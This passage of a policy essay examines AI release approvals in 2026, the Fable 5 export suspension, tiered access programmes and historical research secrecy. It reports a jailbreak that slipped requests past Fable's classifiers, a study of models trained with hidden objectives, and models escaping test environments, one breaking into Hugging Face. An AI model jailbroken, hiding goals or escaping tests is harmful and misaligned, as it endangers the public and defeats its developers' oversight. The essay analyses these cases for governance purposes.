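A refusal also does less harm if it isn't final. Suppose a second reviewer, with the same error rates but independent of the first, checks the 108 blocked proposals. On average, about 18 stay blocked, of which 8 are dangerous. The second check approves about 89 safe projects and one more dangerous one. This is worthwhile unless allowing a dangerous project does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, the second check overturns far fewer refusals.

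### How to tell whether a judge is competent

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's judgement. Someone who approved all 1,000 proposals without reading them would be right 99 per cent of the time, while the careful reviewer in the example is right only 90 per cent of the time. A fair test must measure separately how many dangerous projects a reviewer misses and how many safe ones the reviewer blocks.

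Researchers can test auditors by planting known problems for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model only through an API and could not see its training data, failed. A regulator could test auditors in the same way, giving them both altered and ordinary models, and both sound safety cases and ones with a deliberate error.

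Proving that a judge has a very low error rate would take many trials with planted flaws. A judge who misses 1 per cent of dangerous models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching every one of 300 planted ones. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those a capable model develops on its own, so a good score is stronger evidence that a judge is competent than that the judge is brilliant.

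Evaluators' ordinary work can also provide evidence of how well they judge safety. Two teams could review the same safety case without seeing each other's conclusions, as the NeurIPS committees did with papers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly stresses repeatable tests and expertise as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Evaluators could also record in advance how likely they think particular failures are, so that others can compare their forecasts with what happens. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The most direct evidence would be a public record of what each evaluator advised, what the company did, and how the model behaved afterwards.

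## United States approval of AI models in 2026

The closest thing to a test of letting a government decide which AI work may proceed took place in the United States in the summer of 2026. Within four weeks, the Trump administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its own, and then let both companies go ahead. Congress had not passed a law for approving AI models.

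### A voluntary test with a secret threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began planning a response. An early draft of an executive order gave the government 90 days to review a new model. Trump rejected the draft because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the review period shrank to 30 days.

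Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom officials would help choose. The order sets no waiting time between the partners' access and public release.

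A model that could help design a virus, or that deceived its developer, might fall below the threshold because the benchmark measures only hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

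One clause states that the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks had wanted to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. But another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports.

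### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei on 12 June that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national in the United States access to it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had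 as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the flaws as minor and already known. It argued that nearly all new frontier model releases would stop if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall.

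Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing its own product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

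The two sides may also have defined failure differently. Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. They block hacking tasks that are clearly dangerous or ambiguous and, as a safety margin, a range of requests that are probably harmless. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique only got requests in that margin past the classifiers. An official could therefore correctly report that someone had bypassed the safeguards, even if Anthropic was right that Fable had produced nothing dangerous.

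Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. Companies would benefit from a lenient scale, but even an imperfect public scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about.

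The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos would remain available only to approved American organisations. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a different standard from those alignment researchers use.

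### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

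The next day OpenAI began a preview for about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. Altman's memo to employees, quoted by Quartz (2026), supports Axios' account, since he wrote that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

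OpenAI complied but said such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. It objected that the restrictions kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the release the following day. The preview had lasted 13 days.

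### The framework nobody published

The White House announced that it had met its August deadline for the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that only the companies at the meeting would learn the details, and that officials did not plan to test open-weight models for the time being. This exempts models that nobody can recall after release. The companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been final. The national cyber director,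 the Treasury secretary and Lutnick shared responsibility for the framework.

Five Democratic senators had asked the White House to explain its criteria and the basis for the action against Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published, and that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies for access to their models.

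On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint public commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets this as a decision to stick with self-regulation. But in December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford described the administration as already approving models before release.

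Congress has not replaced these arrangements with a law, but two House bills introduced on 23 July would replace part of them. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new Commerce Department official would license the auditors, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

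The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to what happened in June. Its sponsors complained that Commerce had used export law "awkwardly", The Next Web reports. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. It generally covers systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Roll Call (2026) reports a maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that defied an order for 19 days, as long as Fable was unavailable, could owe up to $380 million.

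By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act released a revised outline in the autumn. In late November, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) cited a New York Times report that disputes between committees were slowing the effort to regulate AI. Months of hearings had produced no bill that both parties could agree on.

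### A last resort, or licensing without a law?

Officials presented the June order as an emergency measure. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. This official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

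That is a better argument for the order than the Amazon report alone. Only safeguards kept Mythos's hacking ability from Fable's users, and researchers had bypassed part of them within three days of the launch. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A government that didn't yet know how serious the problem was could reasonably want time to find out. The dates also fit, because agencies had until 2 July to start strengthening federal systems and Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. But the government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew something Anthropic didn't.

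If Anthropic's account is right, the order also seems to have put the Commerce Department's export officials at odds with its own testers. Anthropic reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It also says that researchers at the department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

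When Trump signed the executive order, Dean Ball predicted that its voluntary programme would really be compulsory approval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. He thought even the administration didn't know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

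Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did, because punishing Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. He worries that a president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back a competitor of a company he had invested in. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

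Critics had some reason to suspect a grudge. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found this label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies denied that the dispute had anything to do with Fable. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes a grudge less likely, because OpenAI had signed the kind of Pentagon contract that Anthropic was fighting over. But it doesn't rule one out, since OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic lost a product already on sale.

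GPT-5.6 is a clearer example than Fable of de facto licensing, in which developers wait for official approval although no law requires it. Anthropic released Fable without waiting for approval, and the government then imposed an actual licence requirement for foreign users. OpenAI faced no such requirement when it waited for approval of GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government impose one on Anthropic.

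### Release decisions and research decisions

Both cases concerned who could use a finished model. Nobody needed government permission to train one, run an alignment experiment or publish a paper. Officials also had an easier task than research reviewers would, because they could test the model and its safeguards and try to repeat the Amazon technique.

A rule about access can still stop research by accident. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would have kept a foreign safety researcher there from studying the company's newest models, however useful the work. Lawmakers can avoid some of these accidents by drafting carefully. For example, the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only "outside a designed evaluation", so deception in a planned experiment would not by itself count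 as an incident.

The government's approval of a release also did not protect the public from research inside the company. The Next Web identifies GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the model cleared on 8 July, as one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, although PYMNTS described them as unreleased. Either way, the break-in came from an internal test, and the government's July decision was about public access.

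### Repairing the procedure

The Atlantic Council's article proposes several changes that would still let the government act against a dangerous model. The table shows which of the problems in June each change addresses.

| Proposed change | Problem in June | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria for restricting a model | Anthropic didn't know what standard Fable had failed | Anyone could have compared Amazon's findings with the threshold for action |
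| A written finding before an order | The letter gave no details of the danger | Anthropic could have answered specific evidence |
| Notice to Congress within 48 hours | Officials and the company dealt with each other in private | Four congressional committees would have seen the finding by 14 June |
| Expiry after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal | The order had no fixed end | Officials could not have used an indefinite ban to bargain |
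| A process for appeal | Anthropic had to negotiate to get its models back | Anthropic could have asked for a narrower order or none |

The article also proposes that the Commerce Department's export bureau be allowed to restrict a model only after the department's testing center has made a written finding. This would address the apparent split between the testers and the export officials, though the center would first need more money and staff. The requirement might also make companies less willing to share information with the testers, so the article recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

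The expiry date would have made the least difference, because the order lasted only 19 days. It would matter more in a longer dispute, in which a company losing customers might accept almost any terms.

The proposed standard for a written finding, "broad, ongoing harm", is too strict. It would probably have prevented the Fable order, since Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak. But it would also prevent an order against a model that was about to help someone make a virus. A better standard would let officials act on written evidence that serious harm was likely, and require stronger evidence to keep the restriction.

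Most of these changes would apply only to formal orders, so they would have done little for OpenAI, which had received only a request. With public criteria, the company would have known what it had to fix, but appeal rights and expiry dates would not have applied to a request. If Congress regulates only formal orders, officials will have a reason to rely on requests backed by an unspoken threat. A law could require the government to publish any request to delay a model, and allow the developer to go ahead after a fixed period unless officials issue a formal order with reasons.

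## Does a permission system create a privileged class of developers?

During the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, about 20 companies could use a model that their competitors couldn't buy. Critics of permission systems expect this to become normal. They argue that only large firms can afford to comply, that these firms will shape the tests, that approved users will get stronger models than everyone else, and that outside researchers will lose the access they need to check safety claims. The evidence is much better for some of these predictions than for others.

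### The cost of complying

Tests, audits and lawyers cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. No frontier licence exists yet, so any price is a guess, but a licence costing $10 million a year would be more than a university group could pay. It would equal 7 per cent of the $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent in a year, but only 0.2 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

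Other industries show that rules can favour large firms, though not always by much. The European Union began enforcing its data protection regulation, the GDPR, in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent. Websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. Bank charters are a closer comparison than the GDPR because they are licences. The number of new American banks fell from well over 100 a year before the financial crisis to fewer than one a year afterwards, and many people blamed new regulation. In 2016 Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that at least 75 per cent of the fall would have happened anyway, because of the weak economy and low interest rates.

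Frontier AI training is already so expensive that only a few firms could compete even with no rules, and a licence costing $10 million would barely change that. The licence could seriously harm academic researchers and developers with smaller budgets, but legislators can exempt both. The earlier version of the FRONTIER Act required audits only from developers that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with MiniMax's computing budget would spend less than half of that in three years, excluding salaries. However, a developer that grows past an exemption's threshold becomes subject to every requirement at once, and may prefer to sell itself to a larger firm.

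A permission system can also delay the leading company more than its followers. Ariel Dora Stern, then at Harvard Business School, found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to market in the United States waited about seven months, or 34 per cent, longer for approval than the second. In June 2026 the American government made demands of Anthropic and OpenAI, while officials had no immediate plans to test open-weight models. If a company leads by three months, a 30-day review that its competitors don't face removes a third of that lead.

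But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be the first with a new type of device, which fits the idea that they could least afford the wait. A permission system can therefore slow the market leader and still discourage newcomers from trying to overtake it.

### Who shapes the tests

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulators usually end up serving the firms they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, firms that know much more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without bribery. An official who needs help to understand a model will probably ask the people who built it.

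Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy by companies, and 10 mentioned company influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The usual complaint about licensing is nearly the opposite, that big companies want strict rules to keep others out. The interviews show what these experts believed two years ago, before company leaders began asking for limits on the pace of AI development, and don't measure how much any rule changed.

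*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which looks at how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites Wei's study alongside an older one that did measure changes to rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses had asked for, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. None of the rules concerned AI, but the finding matters to anyone who wants an agency to write a frontier standard after public consultation.

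Companies can also influence the research that regulators rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) observes that much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, and compares some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel firms. Calls for more evidence can also be sincere, since officials who don't yet know how to judge a safety case need to learn.

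Incumbents are already involved in setting the standards of 2026. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the White House discussed its secret framework with a small group of companies. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains why even a voluntary scheme attracts them. The government's benchmark is classified, so a developer must take part to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the partners who get early access, which makes participation commercially valuable. A developer could still stay out and gamble that the government would do nothing, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after the action against Anthropic.

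None of this proves that the tests favour incumbents, since outsiders can't read the framework. One way to look for bias in a published test is to ask whether a competent newcomer could pass it. Before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. At $200 an hour, a startup could buy 1,000 hours of such testing for $200,000. A rule that required developers to run classifiers like Fable's on their own computers would be much harder for newcomers to meet. An open-weight developer couldn't comply however much it spent, because its users could switch the classifiers off. That might be a good reason to restrict the most dangerous open models, but doing so would also leave the market to companies that sell access.

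### Stronger models for approved users

Companies introduced tiered access before any law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software before other developers had models as good at hacking. According to Fortune (2026), the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

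By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing them first made sense, and their repairs protect everyone who uses the software. But the same announcement predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, and the two hundred partners were at most 0.1 per cent of that number. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to join.

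The split between Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which share one underlying model, made the two classes of user permanent, though the privileged class has since grown. When Anthropic launched version 5 of both, Fable's classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as well as requests that seemed to be copying Fable's abilities to train another model. More than 95 per cent of sessions never triggered a classifier, and in those Fable performed as well as Mythos. But on tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress.

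The benchmarks for version 5.2, released in November, show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on a test of scientific research. An ordinary programmer therefore loses almost nothing without Mythos, but a biologist or a security researcher can lose the capabilities that matter most to them.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets the current rules for security work. Applicants need a paid plan and proof of identity. Individuals must provide a government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie.

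| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps with the review |

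To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply evidence of recent work. A newer firm would have to wait, however skilled its testers. Anyone Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application.

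These rules are clearer than anything the White House has published, and letting individuals in is a large improvement on Glasswing. They still leave Anthropic with a conflict of interest, because it sells its own security product, Claude Security. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security and promised that partners' tools would follow (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In early October, other firms that wanted to build products on the restricted models could register their interest but not apply. Anthropic has since opened applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model, but still accepts none for products whose customers can. This order has a sound safety reason, since a customer who can give Mythos instructions can misuse it. But Anthropic competes with some of the applicants whose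 risk it judges, and no outsider checks its decisions.

Biologists have had less choice. Anthropic at first limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models while it set up a separate access programme with the US government. It now accepts applications for Mythos from life scientists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so a university that buys from a competitor would have to sign a contract with OpenAI before a review of its scientist's application could start.

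### Models that have no public version

The largest gap is between the public and people who can use unreleased models. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that it had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central problem in the theory of quantum computing since 2008. The theorem rules out a quantum computer that can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day.

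Four researchers at Stanford University proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in August. By November they were reading PSI's proof of the full conjecture and writing an explanation of it for other experts. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, recalls graduate students who had built their whole research programmes around it. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much of the success came from the unreleased model and how much from PSI's own software. The case therefore shows that a selected outsider can do remarkable work with a private model, but not that the Stanford group would have proved the conjecture first if it had had the same access.

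*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a private model on a much larger scale in October, when it published 722 mathematics papers that the model had written. Insiders don't always need a private model, though. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample to the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in July. He used Claude Fable 5, which any paying customer could also use by then.

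A week before OpenAI's release, a group of mathematicians that advises the company asked AI laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks any laboratory that continues to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost, and to report how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. Reporting failures would be just as useful in alignment research, where a company might otherwise publish one successful safeguard without mentioning twenty failed attempts.

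Some employees think the best unreleased models should stay private. More than two dozen sources described to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a dangerous and growing gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) shares this worry but argues for release in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. He expects companies to release less as AI speeds up their research, because preparing a model for the public takes staff away from building the next one. He would bar a company from using a model to develop its successor until the public had been able to use it, with safeguards, for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company can't trust its monitors to stop a customer from making a bioweapon, it shouldn't trust them to watch the same model build a stronger one.

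This would make a permission rule reduce privilege, since the company could use its advantage only after sharing it. But a model that obeys its users can be fairly safe with a small vetted staff and still be dangerous in public, because some users are criminals. Patel also suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to catch up. Alignment researchers outside the companies do machine-learning research too, so the public model would refuse to help them under that exception.

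### Checking safety claims from outside

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi warns that restricted access could make it harder to verify recent results independently, according to EconoTimes' *Nadim Kobeissi Flags Access Gap in Advanced AI Research*. This is a small problem for PSI's theorem because the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and anyone can run the check without Anthropic's model. No such program exists for a claim that a model is safe. Checking that claim requires examining the model, and the company chooses who can do so.

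Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, an outsider who catches Fable deceiving users has learned something about Mythos as well. But the classifiers block Fable on the tasks, such as long hacking exercises, in which models have broken out of tests and attacked real systems. A researcher without access to Mythos can't study how it behaves in those tasks. Anthropic could then answer outside critics by pointing out that they had never used Mythos itself. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warned in AI as Normal Technology in 2023 that licensed companies could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders instead of engaging with their arguments.

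Outside researchers had poor access before governments considered approving models, so abolishing official permission wouldn't give them more access. A licence could improve their access if it required developers to admit qualified researchers. It could also reduce access, as the June order against Anthropic did when it cut off foreign nationals. The critics are right that developers are privileged, but most of that privilege comes from owning the model, and the effect of a permission system depends on what the law requires in return for permission.

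### Ways to open the gate

The easiest remedy is to protect people who test models without an invitation. Many developers' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a researcher who tries may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. They suggested that independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics. The proposal would protect people who test public models, but wouldn't give them access to private ones.

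Guaranteed access would go further. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a right to certain data from very large online platforms. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A similar right for AI would let a regulator, instead of Anthropic or OpenAI, choose who examines Mythos or an unreleased model. Access would probably have to start with supervised sessions on the developer's premises, because each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

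Public computing power helps with a different shortage. The US government has run a pilot programme since 2024 that lends researchers computing time, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. With these machines, academics could study large open-weight models in far more depth than a chat window allows. They still couldn't build a rival to Fable, because a frontier training run costs far too much.

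Published criteria have the best evidence behind them. Stern found that a device's novelty had little effect on how long approval took, but that approval became meaningfully faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. Small firms should gain most, because they can't keep former officials on staff to explain what the regulator wants. When testing for dangerous abilities, an authority could publish the standard and procedure, keeping only the test questions secret.

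Tiered access could also be fairer. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking users' credentials because a model can't tell from the words alone whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. A classifier would sort each answer into a risk category as the model produced it. For high-risk categories, such as advanced virology, the system would check whether the user had the right credentials. Users without them would get a refusal that explained what they needed. Borderline answers would go through, with closer logging and a later review.

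The scheme would improve on lobbying by publishing the requirements in advance and having third parties, rather than the AI company, verify identities. For the classifier, Wybitul suggests training a small specialist part of the model on the risky subject alone and starting the check whenever the model uses that part. Nobody has shown that this works in a large language model, but ordinary classifiers could trigger the check in the meantime.

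Wybitul's first version would accept only people whose institution vouches for them, which excludes all independent researchers. Anthropic's actual rules are less strict at the lowest level. Wybitul acknowledges "access inequities" and hopes that better verification will reduce them. That won't help researchers who have no institution to verify, though a professional body or a respected researcher might vouch for them instead.

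Researchers in other countries would gain least from these remedies. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable for a model that can attack power grids, but they also mean that an honest scientist can fail because of the government she lives under, with no way to strengthen her application. European rights of access and American public computers wouldn't necessarily be available to her either.

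She could still study open-weight models, and some of the best are Chinese. She could use them to test many ideas about alignment, but not to check whether a safeguard works on Mythos or whether an American company's claims about its unreleased models are true. Researchers in allied countries may get more access if governments agree to accept one another's vetting.

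## Has restricting scientific knowledge worked?

Keeping a model or a finding from outsiders helps only while they can't get the same thing another way. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back knowledge in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. The main questions about each attempt are who decided, what they withheld and for how long, what this achieved and what its downsides were.

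### Nuclear physics

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, saw that this might lead to a bomb and asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined. On 22 April 1939 it published evidence that each split atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Two days later the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Ministry about a possible new explosive. One group's refusal had ended the attempt to keep the research unpublished, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse.

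Szilard had more success after the war began. Mark and Scher cite Enrico Fermi's later recollection that physicists, not generals, had started the secrecy, and that Szilard was mostly responsible. In February 1940 Szilard held back one of his own papers. That spring he persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the measurement showed that cheap, plentiful graphite would work.

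Later that year the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on uranium before printing them. A committee of scientists asked researchers to delay publishing sensitive papers, though no law required anyone to take part. The *Physical Review* recorded the date it received each paper and printed many of them after the war, so the researchers kept the credit.

In January 1941 the Heidelberg physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded, probably because his sample was impure, that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. The Allies sabotaged and bombed the plant, and the project never got enough heavy water for a working reactor. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist, an expert on classification, who thought the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had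 seen the American result.

Historians doubt that so much depended on one number. Mark Walker, who studied the project's records, found that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had told German Army Ordnance about the problem of impurities in 1941. Officials judged that making graphite pure enough would cost too much when Norway could supply heavy water instead. In 1942 the army decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war. The United States, meanwhile, spent about $2 billion on its bomb and employed more than 100,000 people. Secrecy may have kept Germany from building a working reactor, but it probably isn't why Germany never built a bomb.

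Secrecy about fission research also led a Soviet physicist to suspect that the United States was working on a bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

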